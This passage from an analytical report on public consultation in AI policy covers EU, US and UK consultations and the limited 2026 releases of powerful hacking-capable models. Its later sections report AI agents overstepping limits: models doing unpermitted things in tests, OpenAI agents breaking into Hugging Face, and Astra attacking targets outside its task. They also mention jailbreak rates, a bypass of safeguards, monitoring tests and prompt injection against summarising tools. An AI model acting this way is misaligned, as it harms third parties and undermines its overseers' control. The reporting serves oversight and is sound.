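The Commission could have issued common rules of its own if the code had turned out to be inadequate. This threat would have been more convincing with more time, but the code's final text appeared only three weeks before the act's duties were to apply in August 2025.

### Signatures and enforcement

In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* names three of the largest signatories, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google and Microsoft had made much the same objection to the drafts but signed the final version.

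Meta must still obey the act and find its own way to show that it does. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early October it did not seem to have published any decision that assessed a company against the code, so it is unclear how strictly the Commission will read the exceptions to outside evaluation, or whether it will challenge a developer that leaves discrimination out of its risk assessment.

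People outside the Commission will find it hard to follow how developers manage risks under the code. The first draft would have required developers to publish their risk frameworks and reports, apart from sensitive passages. The final code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It lists community consultations as one way to gather evidence about a risk, but these are optional, so a signatory can meet its duties without consulting any affected community.

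## Written public comments on open model weights and on copyright

Anyone may respond to an open written consultation, whereas companies and campaign groups had to qualify before they could comment on the EU code of practice. A public body publishes a paper with background information, a list of questions and a deadline. Officials read the responses, sort them by theme and publish a summary, often with their plans. Respondents select themselves, and the paper is usually the only information the public body gives them.

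Officials don't have to do what most respondents want. English courts expect a public body to consult before it has made up its mind, to give people enough information and time to respond properly, and to consider the responses conscientiously. US agencies must answer significant comments when they make binding rules, but not when they only ask for views. Neither arrangement ranks higher than consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, however many respondents agree.

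Two such consultations dealt with choices that every AI developer faces: whether to publish a model, and what to train it on.

| | US, open weights | UK, copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 26, 2024 | December 17, 2024 |
| Time to respond | 30 days | 70 days |
| Responses | 332 | 11,520 |
| Official report | July 2024 | March 2026 |

### Whether to restrict open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its answers. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Hospitals and banks can then use it without sending data to the developer, but other users can strip out its safeguards. The developer can't cut off access later, as it could with a closed model, because it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

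President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, to consult the public on open weights and advise him. The agency asked its questions in NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and also held two public events. Its final report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), quotes comments from companies such as Google, Intel and GitHub, trade associations, academics, and non-profits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. NTIA compared three policies:

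| Policy | Main arguments for | Main arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict open weights | Makes it harder to misuse models for weapons or cyberattacks | Slows research, including on safety, and achieves little if other countries keep publishing weights |
| Monitor and prepare to act | Gives the government time to gather evidence and target specific risks | Costs money, burdens small companies and may expose trade secrets |
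| Accept or promote openness | Helps small businesses and academics, with the least regulation | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce the risks |

In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open model weights or to rule them out permanently, so it recommended monitoring. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act once a model crossed them.

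NTIA gave the example of the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. If only a person with a relevant doctorate could build one, using materials from a lightly regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. If an average person could build one with materials from a local shop, the government would consider restricting open weights, restricting the materials, or tightening controls on how customers retrain closed models.

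This seems reasonable, but it only works if the warning comes before the release. NTIA conceded that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after a developer had built or released a model with the dangerous capability. It therefore wanted the government to track how long open models take to match the best closed ones, since that is roughly how long officials have to act. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

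#### The marginal risk test

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies. Its endnotes quote at least seven commenters who asked for this approach, including the academic Rishi Bommasani and his colleagues, who gave search engines as an example of existing technology. The test prevents the government from treating an open model more harshly than an equally dangerous closed one.

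However, small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of ten releases makes an attack 5% more likely than before, no single release looks alarming, but the attack ends up 63% more likely (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63).

The test also depends on what already exists. The consultation covered models that the executive order had defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters and posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. According to NTIA, people use far smaller open models to create sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. A larger model that can make the same images may add little marginal risk. People who appear in such images are already harmed, but a consultation about large models isn't an obvious place for them to report it.

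The seven comments showed NTIA that groups with different interests supported the test. One of them, the US policy group Open Technology Institute, welcomed the agency's "broad approach" in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024). The comments don't prove that commenters gave NTIA the idea, because Bommasani and others had already argued for the test in print.

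NTIA (2024) was more enthusiastic in its fact sheet than in its analysis. In the fact sheet, it described its advice as "in support of making the key components of powerful AI models widely available". Someone who read only that would probably not guess that the agency had found the evidence inconclusive in both directions.

That advice has since been superseded. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers while promising a supportive environment for open models. US policy has moved from tolerating open weights to encouraging them. The change of president probably explains more of that shift than any of the 332 comments.

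### Whether developers may train on copyrighted work

A developer who copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs the owners' permission. The government proposed a copyright exception that would let developers use any work they could lawfully access, such as a public web page, unless the owner had opted out. It called this option 3 and told respondents from the start that it was the preferred option.

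The results come from the UK government's progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and its full account, the *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Option | Online responses only (2025) | Online and email (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: leave the law unchanged | 7% | 10% |
| 1: require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2: exception without an opt-out | 0.5% | Lowest, no figure |
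| 3: exception with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |

The 2026 figures differ because officials added the preferences of people who had answered by email, who sent 1,410 of the 11,520 responses. The two columns imply that option 1 had about 8,900 supporters online and 9,330 overall, which leaves about 430 among the emailers, or 31%. The same subtraction gives about 31% for option 0. Rounding could move either figure by about eight points. The emailers were therefore much less likely than online respondents to support option 1, and about a third of them may have chosen neither option.

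Options 0 and 1 differed less than it seems, though. Many supporters of option 1 were happy with the existing law and mainly wanted developers to disclose what they had used, so that copyright owners could enforce it. Together the two options had 95% support online and 91% overall. These combined figures are a clearer finding than those for option 1 alone, because all these respondents opposed a new broad exception.

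#### Who wanted what

The government describes the views of each sector in words. Most respondents from the creative industries wanted licences in all cases, while most from the technology sector, including AI developers, preferred option 2 or 3. The details are less tidy:

| Respondent | Position |
|---|---|
| UK Music, Publishers' Association | Option 1 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Option 2 |
| Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies | Option 2 |
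| Google | A modified option 3, plus an exception for research |
| techUK, the technology trade body | Some members accepted option 3 as a minimum |
| Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance | A wider exception for research |

The government's proposal had few supporters, even among the companies it was meant to attract. Creators expected opting out to be so difficult that few individuals would manage it. Several developers instead expected so many copyright owners to opt out that the exception would be useless. UK government officials concluded that they could not predict which would happen.

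Creators and their organisations sent most of the responses. Fewer came from people who use AI tools at work and might gain from cheaper or better ones. Those who responded included researchers and museums, but the government acknowledges that they may not reflect all the sectors that use AI. Patients who might benefit from a diagnostic model also have an interest in the outcome, but it is small and uncertain, and few people would answer a long questionnaire about copyright because of it.

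#### How the government's position changed

In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred option 3, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the industry and in other countries' law. It decided to gather more evidence and leave copyright law on AI training unchanged for now, rather than adopt option 1. Leaving the law unchanged is in practice option 0, which 10% chose.

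In this case, the majority of respondents were able to stop a proposal but could not get one adopted on disclosure. More than 90% of those who answered the question wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material, but the government offered only to work with industry on best practice.

The government also faced pressure from outside the consultation, so its response can't be attributed to the written submissions alone. Squire Patton Boggs' *UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm article, mentions a high-profile campaign by famous people in the creative industries. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, also a law firm article, describes a long dispute in Parliament, where a data bill passed back and forth between the two houses over amendments on copyright. The compromise obliged the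 government to publish a report and an economic assessment by March 18, 2026. Without the dispute, ministers could have responded later or in less detail.

The government kept consulting after the deadline, but less openly. Ministers met representatives of the creative, media and AI sectors, and officials set up four working groups with more than 50 members between them. This was more balanced than the drafting of the EU code, where model providers met the drafters separately. But an illustrator who had sent in a response could join only if the government invited her.

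The law firm Osborne Clarke considers all the options still open. The UK government's economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives only illustrative costs and benefits and identifies areas that need more evidence.

### What creators could not see

UK government officials accept that creators often do not know whether a training dataset contains their work. UK law does not require developers to tell them. A copyright owner who suspects their work was used can sue and obtain documents from the developer, but few individuals can afford to.

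An illustrator choosing between options 1 and 3 would benefit from knowing whether developers have already used her drawings, whether opting out now would affect existing models, whether developers obey opt-outs, and what a licence would earn her. She can find out very little of this. She can use a file called robots.txt on her website to ask automated programs called crawlers not to copy certain pages. But she can't put one on a shop or fan site that also displays her drawings, and some respondents reported crawlers that hide their identity to get round such blocks.

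Court cases have not filled the gap. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the first UK judgment on AI training and copyright, the High Court found no evidence that the model contained Getty's works. It held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained such works. Outsiders can hardly check whether a model does. The case was under appeal when the government reported in March 2026.

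This information asymmetry makes the 81% hard to interpret. Some respondents would presumably want to be asked first whatever the facts were, because they see consent as a matter of principle. UK Music took that position. Others may have rejected an opt-out because they didn't trust it to work, and might change their minds if it did. A trial could have helped separate the two groups. The government could have asked a few hundred creators to opt their work out, checked with developers how many opt-outs their crawlers recognised, and then asked the question again, along with the results.

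Developers also lacked some information, such as who owns the rights in each item they copy. But they knew much more about their own datasets, and most opposed giving details of individual works, which they thought would be costly and put trade secrets at risk. The strong support for disclosure perhaps depends less on missing facts than any other preference in this consultation, since people can know they want information before they have it.

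### One pile of comments, three majorities

Officials who count responses also have to decide what to count. In a hypothetical consultation, a government receives 1,000 comments on three policies: licences in all cases, an opt-out, and an exception for research only.

- A writers' union has 12,000 members, and 800 of them send in its template letter asking for licences.
- 180 small technology companies, with 6,000 staff in total, each ask for an opt-out.
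- 20 universities, with 42,000 researchers in total, each ask for the research exception.

| Counted by | Licences | Opt-out | Research exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | **80%** | 18% | 2% |
| Organisation | 0.5% | **90%** | 10% |
| People affected | 20% | 10% | **70%** |

Each policy has the most support in one row of the table. The organisation count includes the union's campaign only once, so licences get 1 of 201. The last row counts all 60,000 people the commenters claim to represent.

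Each method has a flaw that the losing side will point out. Counting submissions favours whoever runs the best campaign. Counting organisations gives a company of five people as much weight as a union of 12,000. Counting people affected assumes that universities represent the views of their researchers, who may never have heard of the consultation and may write books themselves. It also treats everyone as equally affected. If the decision matters five times as much to a writer as to anyone else, the 12,000 writers count as 60,000 out of a weighted total of 108,000, and the licence option wins again with 56%.

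No formula can determine how much weight to give each comment, because that depends on who is affected and how much. A careful summary would show more than one count and give the reasons behind each position. The UK government counted every response separately, including those based on templates, and reported the views of different sectors alongside the totals.

### Template letters

Organisations and individuals distributed template letters and ready-made survey answers for the UK consultation. UK government officials counted over 3,000 responses based on these and called them "just under a third" of the total. (3,000 would be 26%. A third would be about 3,800.)

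Template responses may have inflated the majority for option 1, but the majority remains even under the assumption least favourable to the campaigns, which is that there were 3,700 template responses and all of them backed option 1. Removing them leaves about 5,630 supporters among 7,820 responses, or 72%, and raises support for option 3 only to about 4%.

Discarding template letters entirely would be a mistake. A photographer may know that she wants to be paid but not know what a data mining exception is, and a professional association can explain how the proposal affects her so that she doesn't have to research it herself. One widely used template argued that small creators would be the least likely to opt out and the easiest for AI to outcompete, which is relevant regardless of how many people copied it.

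A template response reveals little about what the sender understands, since they may have studied the options or read only the campaign's email. Officials could ask each respondent two or three factual questions, such as whether option 3 would let owners refuse, and report the answers for template and original responses separately. This would also show whether people who wrote their own responses were better informed.

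### Machine-written comments

Officials can recognise a template letter because the same sentences appear in many comments. A language model can turn one letter into a thousand that have no sentences in common, each with its own invented anecdote.

Public comment processes were receiving fake comments before chatbots existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, and one college student submitted about 7.7 million on the other side. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a health insurance proposal in Idaho, more than half of the total. People who later tried to tell them from genuine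 comments did no better than chance.

In a more recent case, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 emails in 2025 against proposed rules on gas appliances, and its board voted the rules down. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the emails had come through a campaigning platform that advertises its use of AI, and that some supposed senders told the agency they had not written them. Using false names would be just as serious if a person had written the emails. The reported facts don't show how much of the text a model wrote, or that the emails decided the vote.

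The UK government has not published an estimate of how many copyright responses were written by AI, and it would struggle to produce one. AI-text detectors miss some machine-written text and flag some human writing. They would also flag people who write poor English and may have used a chatbot to express their own views. Officials would do better to check whether the senders exist and agree with the responses, for instance by contacting a random sample. If 10 of 200 deny having sent a response, about 5% of all responses are probably fake.

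Fake comments do the most damage where officials count submissions. If officials look only for new facts and arguments, another version of the same letter adds nothing, but somebody still has to read it. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 extra comments would take 25,000 hours to read, or about eight weeks of full-time work for 80 people.

### AI tools that summarise responses

After the UK's copyright consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every response, without AI or other automated tools. The Intellectual Property Office assigned about 80 officials and analysts to read them, an average of about 144 responses each. They recorded the themes in each answer and whether it was positive or negative, and others checked that they did this consistently.

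The promise suited the subject because many respondents were complaining that companies fed their writing to AI systems without asking. It was also expensive, and governments are looking for alternatives. In May 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, one of the departments behind the copyright consultation, announced that the Scottish Government had tried the department's AI tool, Consult, on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures. The department reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials had.

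That is encouraging for common themes, but less so for points that only one or two people make. A tool can match the officials on all the main themes and still miss the one letter that identifies a legal error. A stricter test would plant rare but important points in a set of responses and compare how many the tool and the officials find. Officials would also need to check whether a respondent could manipulate the tool, for example by putting instructions to it in a comment. The tool only has to be at least as good as a person reading their 140th response that month, since human readers also get tired and miss things.

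### What open comment does well

The best reason to let anyone write in is that the organiser doesn't know who has the missing fact. Several UK responses raised practical problems with the opt-out:

- Dr Alina Trapova of University College London asked whether an owner could still opt out after a developer had copied the work, and whether an opt-out would cover one copy or all of them.
- Other respondents asked what happens to a song if one co-writer opts out and the other doesn't.
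- OpenAI warned that it might have to check for new opt-outs and remove works before every training run.

Whether the policy worked would depend on the answers to these questions, and one informed respondent was enough to raise each of them. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen adults would probably have missed all three. GitHub, which hosts software, similarly told NTIA in the US that most files posted online remain obscure, so whether a model becomes widely available depends partly on the platforms that spread it. Others argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech might cover the publication of weights, so courts could strike down even a sensible restriction.

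Respondents can also propose something that isn't on the list. The UK government asked about research exceptions but did not make one a main option. The most popular alternative was an exception limited to certain uses, such as scientific research. Some of its supporters wanted it to cover AI that analyses works but not AI that generates competing ones. Some broadcasters and other content distributors were open to a version of this. An advocate for creators' rights said that if the law had to change, it should consider a model's purpose and its effect on the market. The government has promised to gather evidence on such alternatives. It doesn't yet know how many creators would accept one, because the percentages cover only the four options it offered in 2024.

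## Limited model releases in 2026 and who was consulted

The illustrators who answered the UK's copyright consultation lacked important facts, but they knew the government was about to make a decision. By contrast, people outside an AI company often learn that a model exists only after the company has decided what to do with it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each developed a model so good at attacking computer systems that they restricted access to it. Neither company consulted the public, though both involved some outsiders.

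### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that proved extremely good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a published report on its abilities and safety tests, reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong abilities. For the first time, the company reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Staff got an early version on February 24.

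Anthropic announced the model on April 7, six weeks later. By then, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. The aim was for them to repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

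Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then, and outside groups had tested it, including government organisations that Anthropic doesn't name. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, the company said it had briefed two US agencies before the launch. One was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. The public first heard of the model about two weeks before the announcement, when Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft blog post.

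Anthropic does not say that any of these outsiders had a role in the release decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction.

The US government became more involved after the launch. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a White House meeting on April 17, when the administration wanted wider access to the model. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) says the *Wall Street Journal* reported twelve days later that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 companies. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it was having "collaborative conversations" with the government about adding organisations. 9to5Mac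 (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the government. Officials may have delayed the expansion or influenced the list, but the public statements don't show whether they did either.

#### When the government stopped a release

The government's power was much clearer with the next models. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for all users.

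Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that much weaker models could find the same flaws, but still trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

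An outside body could therefore change a release, though it did not explain its order. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the executive order made the review voluntary and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned the public about Astra much sooner. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

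- It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating but judged the company's safeguards sufficient for release.

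The release began two days later. A small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The warning came 27 days before the release, but neither announcement invited public comment.

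OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names several outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company. According to the card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report on the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can read only a summary of that report.

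| | Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First dated sign of concern | By February 24 | August 6 |
| Official public announcement | April 7 | August 7 |
| Time between them | At least 42 days | 1 day |
| Start of release | April 7, to selected organisations | September 3, with limits on cybersecurity functions |
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership |

The gaps start from slightly different points. In February Anthropic was worried about a powerful model in general, and it doesn't say when it discovered how well the model could hack. OpenAI's date marks a formal conclusion that some of its staff may have expected for days. Still, OpenAI showed that a company can announce a danger before finishing its tests.

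### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it had no permission to do.

This looks like a sensible decision, and few people would demand a vote on releasing a model that fails such tests. But outsiders can't tell whether it failed one test in ten or one in a thousand, or whether the Astra model already on sale would have done better. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, says that version 6.1 could largely be trained within a week. If so, a consultation on every version could easily take longer than the training.

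### What affected people could not know

Information asymmetry is worse here than in any of the other cases because affected people may not know a decision is being made. Almost everyone who uses a computer depends on software in which Mythos Preview found flaws. But from February 24 until the leak, a hospital manager, for example, could not have had any preference about releasing the model because she didn't know it existed.

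Even after the announcement, Anthropic had good reasons to withhold details. Publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws as the new bottleneck, so some may have to stay secret for a long time. Full details of a safeguard can also help people bypass it, and a developer's training methods are valuable to its competitors.

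The hospital manager needs to know roughly how many important systems the model can break into, how long repairs take, how often the safeguards fail and who will get access, but not which line of code is faulty. A company can publish most of what she needs without helping an attacker much.

For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. It is practically impossible to write a different document with the same hash, so once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that it had them in April. A developer could do the same with its internal risk assessments by publishing the hash immediately and the text once it is safe to release. This would make it harder for the developer to claim later that it hadn't known about a risk, but it would not inform anyone in time to influence the model's release.

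Developers sometimes don't know what their own agents have done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Rules that require companies to report what they know would not have revealed OpenAI's role during those four days.

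### Substitutes for asking the public

#### System cards

System cards convey facts about a model but not the public's preferences. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long and fairly candid. In it, Anthropic concludes that the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions is "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admits that its judgements increasingly rest on subjective impressions. But the card gives no probability for this risk and doesn't address whether the people exposed to it would also consider it low enough.

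Published figures can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%

The figure covers only the model, and OpenAI adds other filters, so the real chance is probably much lower, though few readers could work out by how much.

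OpenAI also revised the card on September 9, six days after the release, to add that observing no failures in its tests of Astra's behaviour does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

#### Government institutes

Institutes such as AISI and CAISI mainly convey facts, but they can find things that a company's own tests miss. OpenAI built a test with "honeypots", tempting targets that a model has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task in a minority of AISI's simulations, even when the limits were explicit. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates for one kind of attack of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber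 filters switched off.

These results don't necessarily conflict. AISI counted completed attacks, so Astra may have scored higher partly because it is better at hacking. But someone who read only about the honeypots would have formed far too favourable an impression.

Institutes depend on companies for access and time. AISI could not complete all its planned tests of whether monitoring would catch Astra misbehaving. In an earlier, more serious case, described in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with that model's safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. Under Trump's executive order, developers may give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners. This access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, according to a condition quoted in NTD's *Trump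 Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026), so officials may learn a great deal that they can't pass on.

These institutes' job is to measure what a model can do, not to convey the public's preferences. Elected governments oversee them, but voters have not told the institutes how much risk to accept. A government also answers only to its own citizens, but Mythos Preview found flaws in browsers used worldwide, and the US decided whether foreigners could use the model's successor.

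#### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI. These evaluators could see test results as they arrived instead of getting a nearly finished model and a deadline. They might have seen the early signs in Mythos Preview's training, or the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

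This would give outsiders much better facts but would still not elicit their preferences. An expert who spends months with a developer's staff may also come to see risks as the staff do, and depends on the company for continued access. To be useful to the public, evaluators would need the right to publish their conclusions, or at least take them to a regulator, without the company's approval.

#### Trusted representatives under confidentiality

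Representatives who agree to keep secrets could convey both facts and preferences. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee works somewhat like this: a few members of parliament examine secret material and publish reports with the sensitive parts removed. For an AI release, a developer or government could brief a small panel that includes hospital staff, operators of small utilities and some people chosen by lottery. The panel could question the evaluators and then publish its recommendation, along with any reasons that it can safely give. (Some developers of AI mediators would instead show the secret facts to an AI agent that represents each person.)

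The Glasswing partners are the closest existing equivalent to an informed affected community, because they learned confidential facts and had interests of their own. But Anthropic chose them for the software they maintain. JPMorganChase, for example, can say what a large bank needs but has no mandate to speak for its customers.

A panel would have its own weaknesses. Its members could not fully explain their recommendation to the people they represent, who would have to trust it without being able to check it. The developer could still decide what to put in the briefing, so the panel would need to hear directly from independent testers.

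### How much risk people accept

Surveys suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this means developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this means fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup presented slower development as the trade-off for safety, but didn't mention what people would lose by waiting, such as better medicines or an advantage over China.

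The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2025. Of these, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. No test can prove that a system is completely safe, so requiring proof of safety, taken literally, also amounts to a ban. Many respondents may have meant a standard more like those for aircraft, which allow a very small risk.

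Neither survey asked people how much risk they would accept, or in return for what. To guide a release decision, a survey would need to ask something more specific, such as whether a company should release a model to everyone if this would help small organisations repair their software but cause one extra serious cyberattack every ten years. The deliberative polls in the earlier cases don't answer this question either, since they dealt with chatbots, agents, glasses and state law.

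The evidence on whether better-informed people would accept more risk is mixed. In Pew surveys published in 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the US public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Yet the two groups hardly differed on regulation, with 56% of experts and 58% of the public worrying more that the government would not go far enough than that it would go too far. The experts also work on AI, so their optimism may come from their jobs as much as from their knowledge. Lundgren and Tallberg found a link between knowledge and support for regulation, which is another reason not to assume that resistance to fast releases simply reflects ignorance. A deliberative poll with a control group would be a better test than either comparison.

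### Expert judgement or consent

The strongest argument for leaving release decisions to experts is that the evidence is hard to interpret. During OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but specialists then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A panel of ordinary people would struggle to decide whether these results amount to a Critical ability.

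Consultation also takes time that defenders need. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that models anyone can download might match the leading ones at finding bugs in about six months. A consultation that took about three months would leave defenders with a much shorter head start. Affected people may also prefer to leave some safety decisions to experts, as most passengers probably do when deciding whether an aircraft is airworthy.

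However, passengers choose to fly, and a public authority sets the standard that aircraft must meet. People who have never used a chatbot can still lose access to their hospital records in an attack that a model made possible. Safety regulators treat such imposed risks more strictly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, tolerates an annual risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 for workers, but only 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Anthropic and OpenAI set their own limits and profit from releasing their models.

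Requiring the consent of everyone exposed to the risks would go too far, because a single objector could block any release. Keeping a model private also creates risks, so the requirement would not give a clear answer. Organisations outside Glasswing had to wait for repairs that the model could have helped them make, and Platformer points out that the incentive to steal Anthropic's model had grown. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a weaker condition, that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This allows releases without unanimous consent, but the company that imposes the risk should not be the only judge of whether the system is fair.

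The two cases partly concern different questions. Experts are better placed to estimate how much a release raises the chance of a serious attack. Deciding whether the benefits justify that increase, and who should get access first, requires value judgments. OpenAI's statement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk combines an estimate of the risk with a judgment that it is acceptable.

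The public could answer the questions about values before a dangerous model exists, when there is nothing secret to protect. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, more than two and a half years before it rated Astra Critical. It could have asked a representative sample of the public to consider a hypothetical model with Critical-level abilities and several ways of releasing it, and to say which conditions the company should meet first. Experts would then only have had to decide whether OpenAI had met those conditions for Astra.

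However, rules agreed in advance will miss some dangers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking skills, although its policy did not require this. A public mandate based on that policy would not have helped in April. Such a mandate would need a default for unforeseen dangers, such as restricting access until a panel has considered the new facts.

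## AI mediators and AI representatives in consultations

A developer that wants to release a model within weeks has little time to run a citizens' panel, and few people could sit on a panel for every AI decision that affects them. Language models might ease both problems. An AI mediator drafts statements that a group of people might all accept. An AI representative interviews one person and then argues on their behalf in a discussion they don't attend.

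### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a mediator that Google DeepMind built. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Participants deal only with the machine and never with each other:

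1. Each of about five people privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how she would rank the candidates.
4. The machine counts these predicted rankings like ballots and shows the group the statements that do best. Participants then rank them for real, and the same counting rule picks a winner.
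5. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to draft and select new statements, and the group ranks those.
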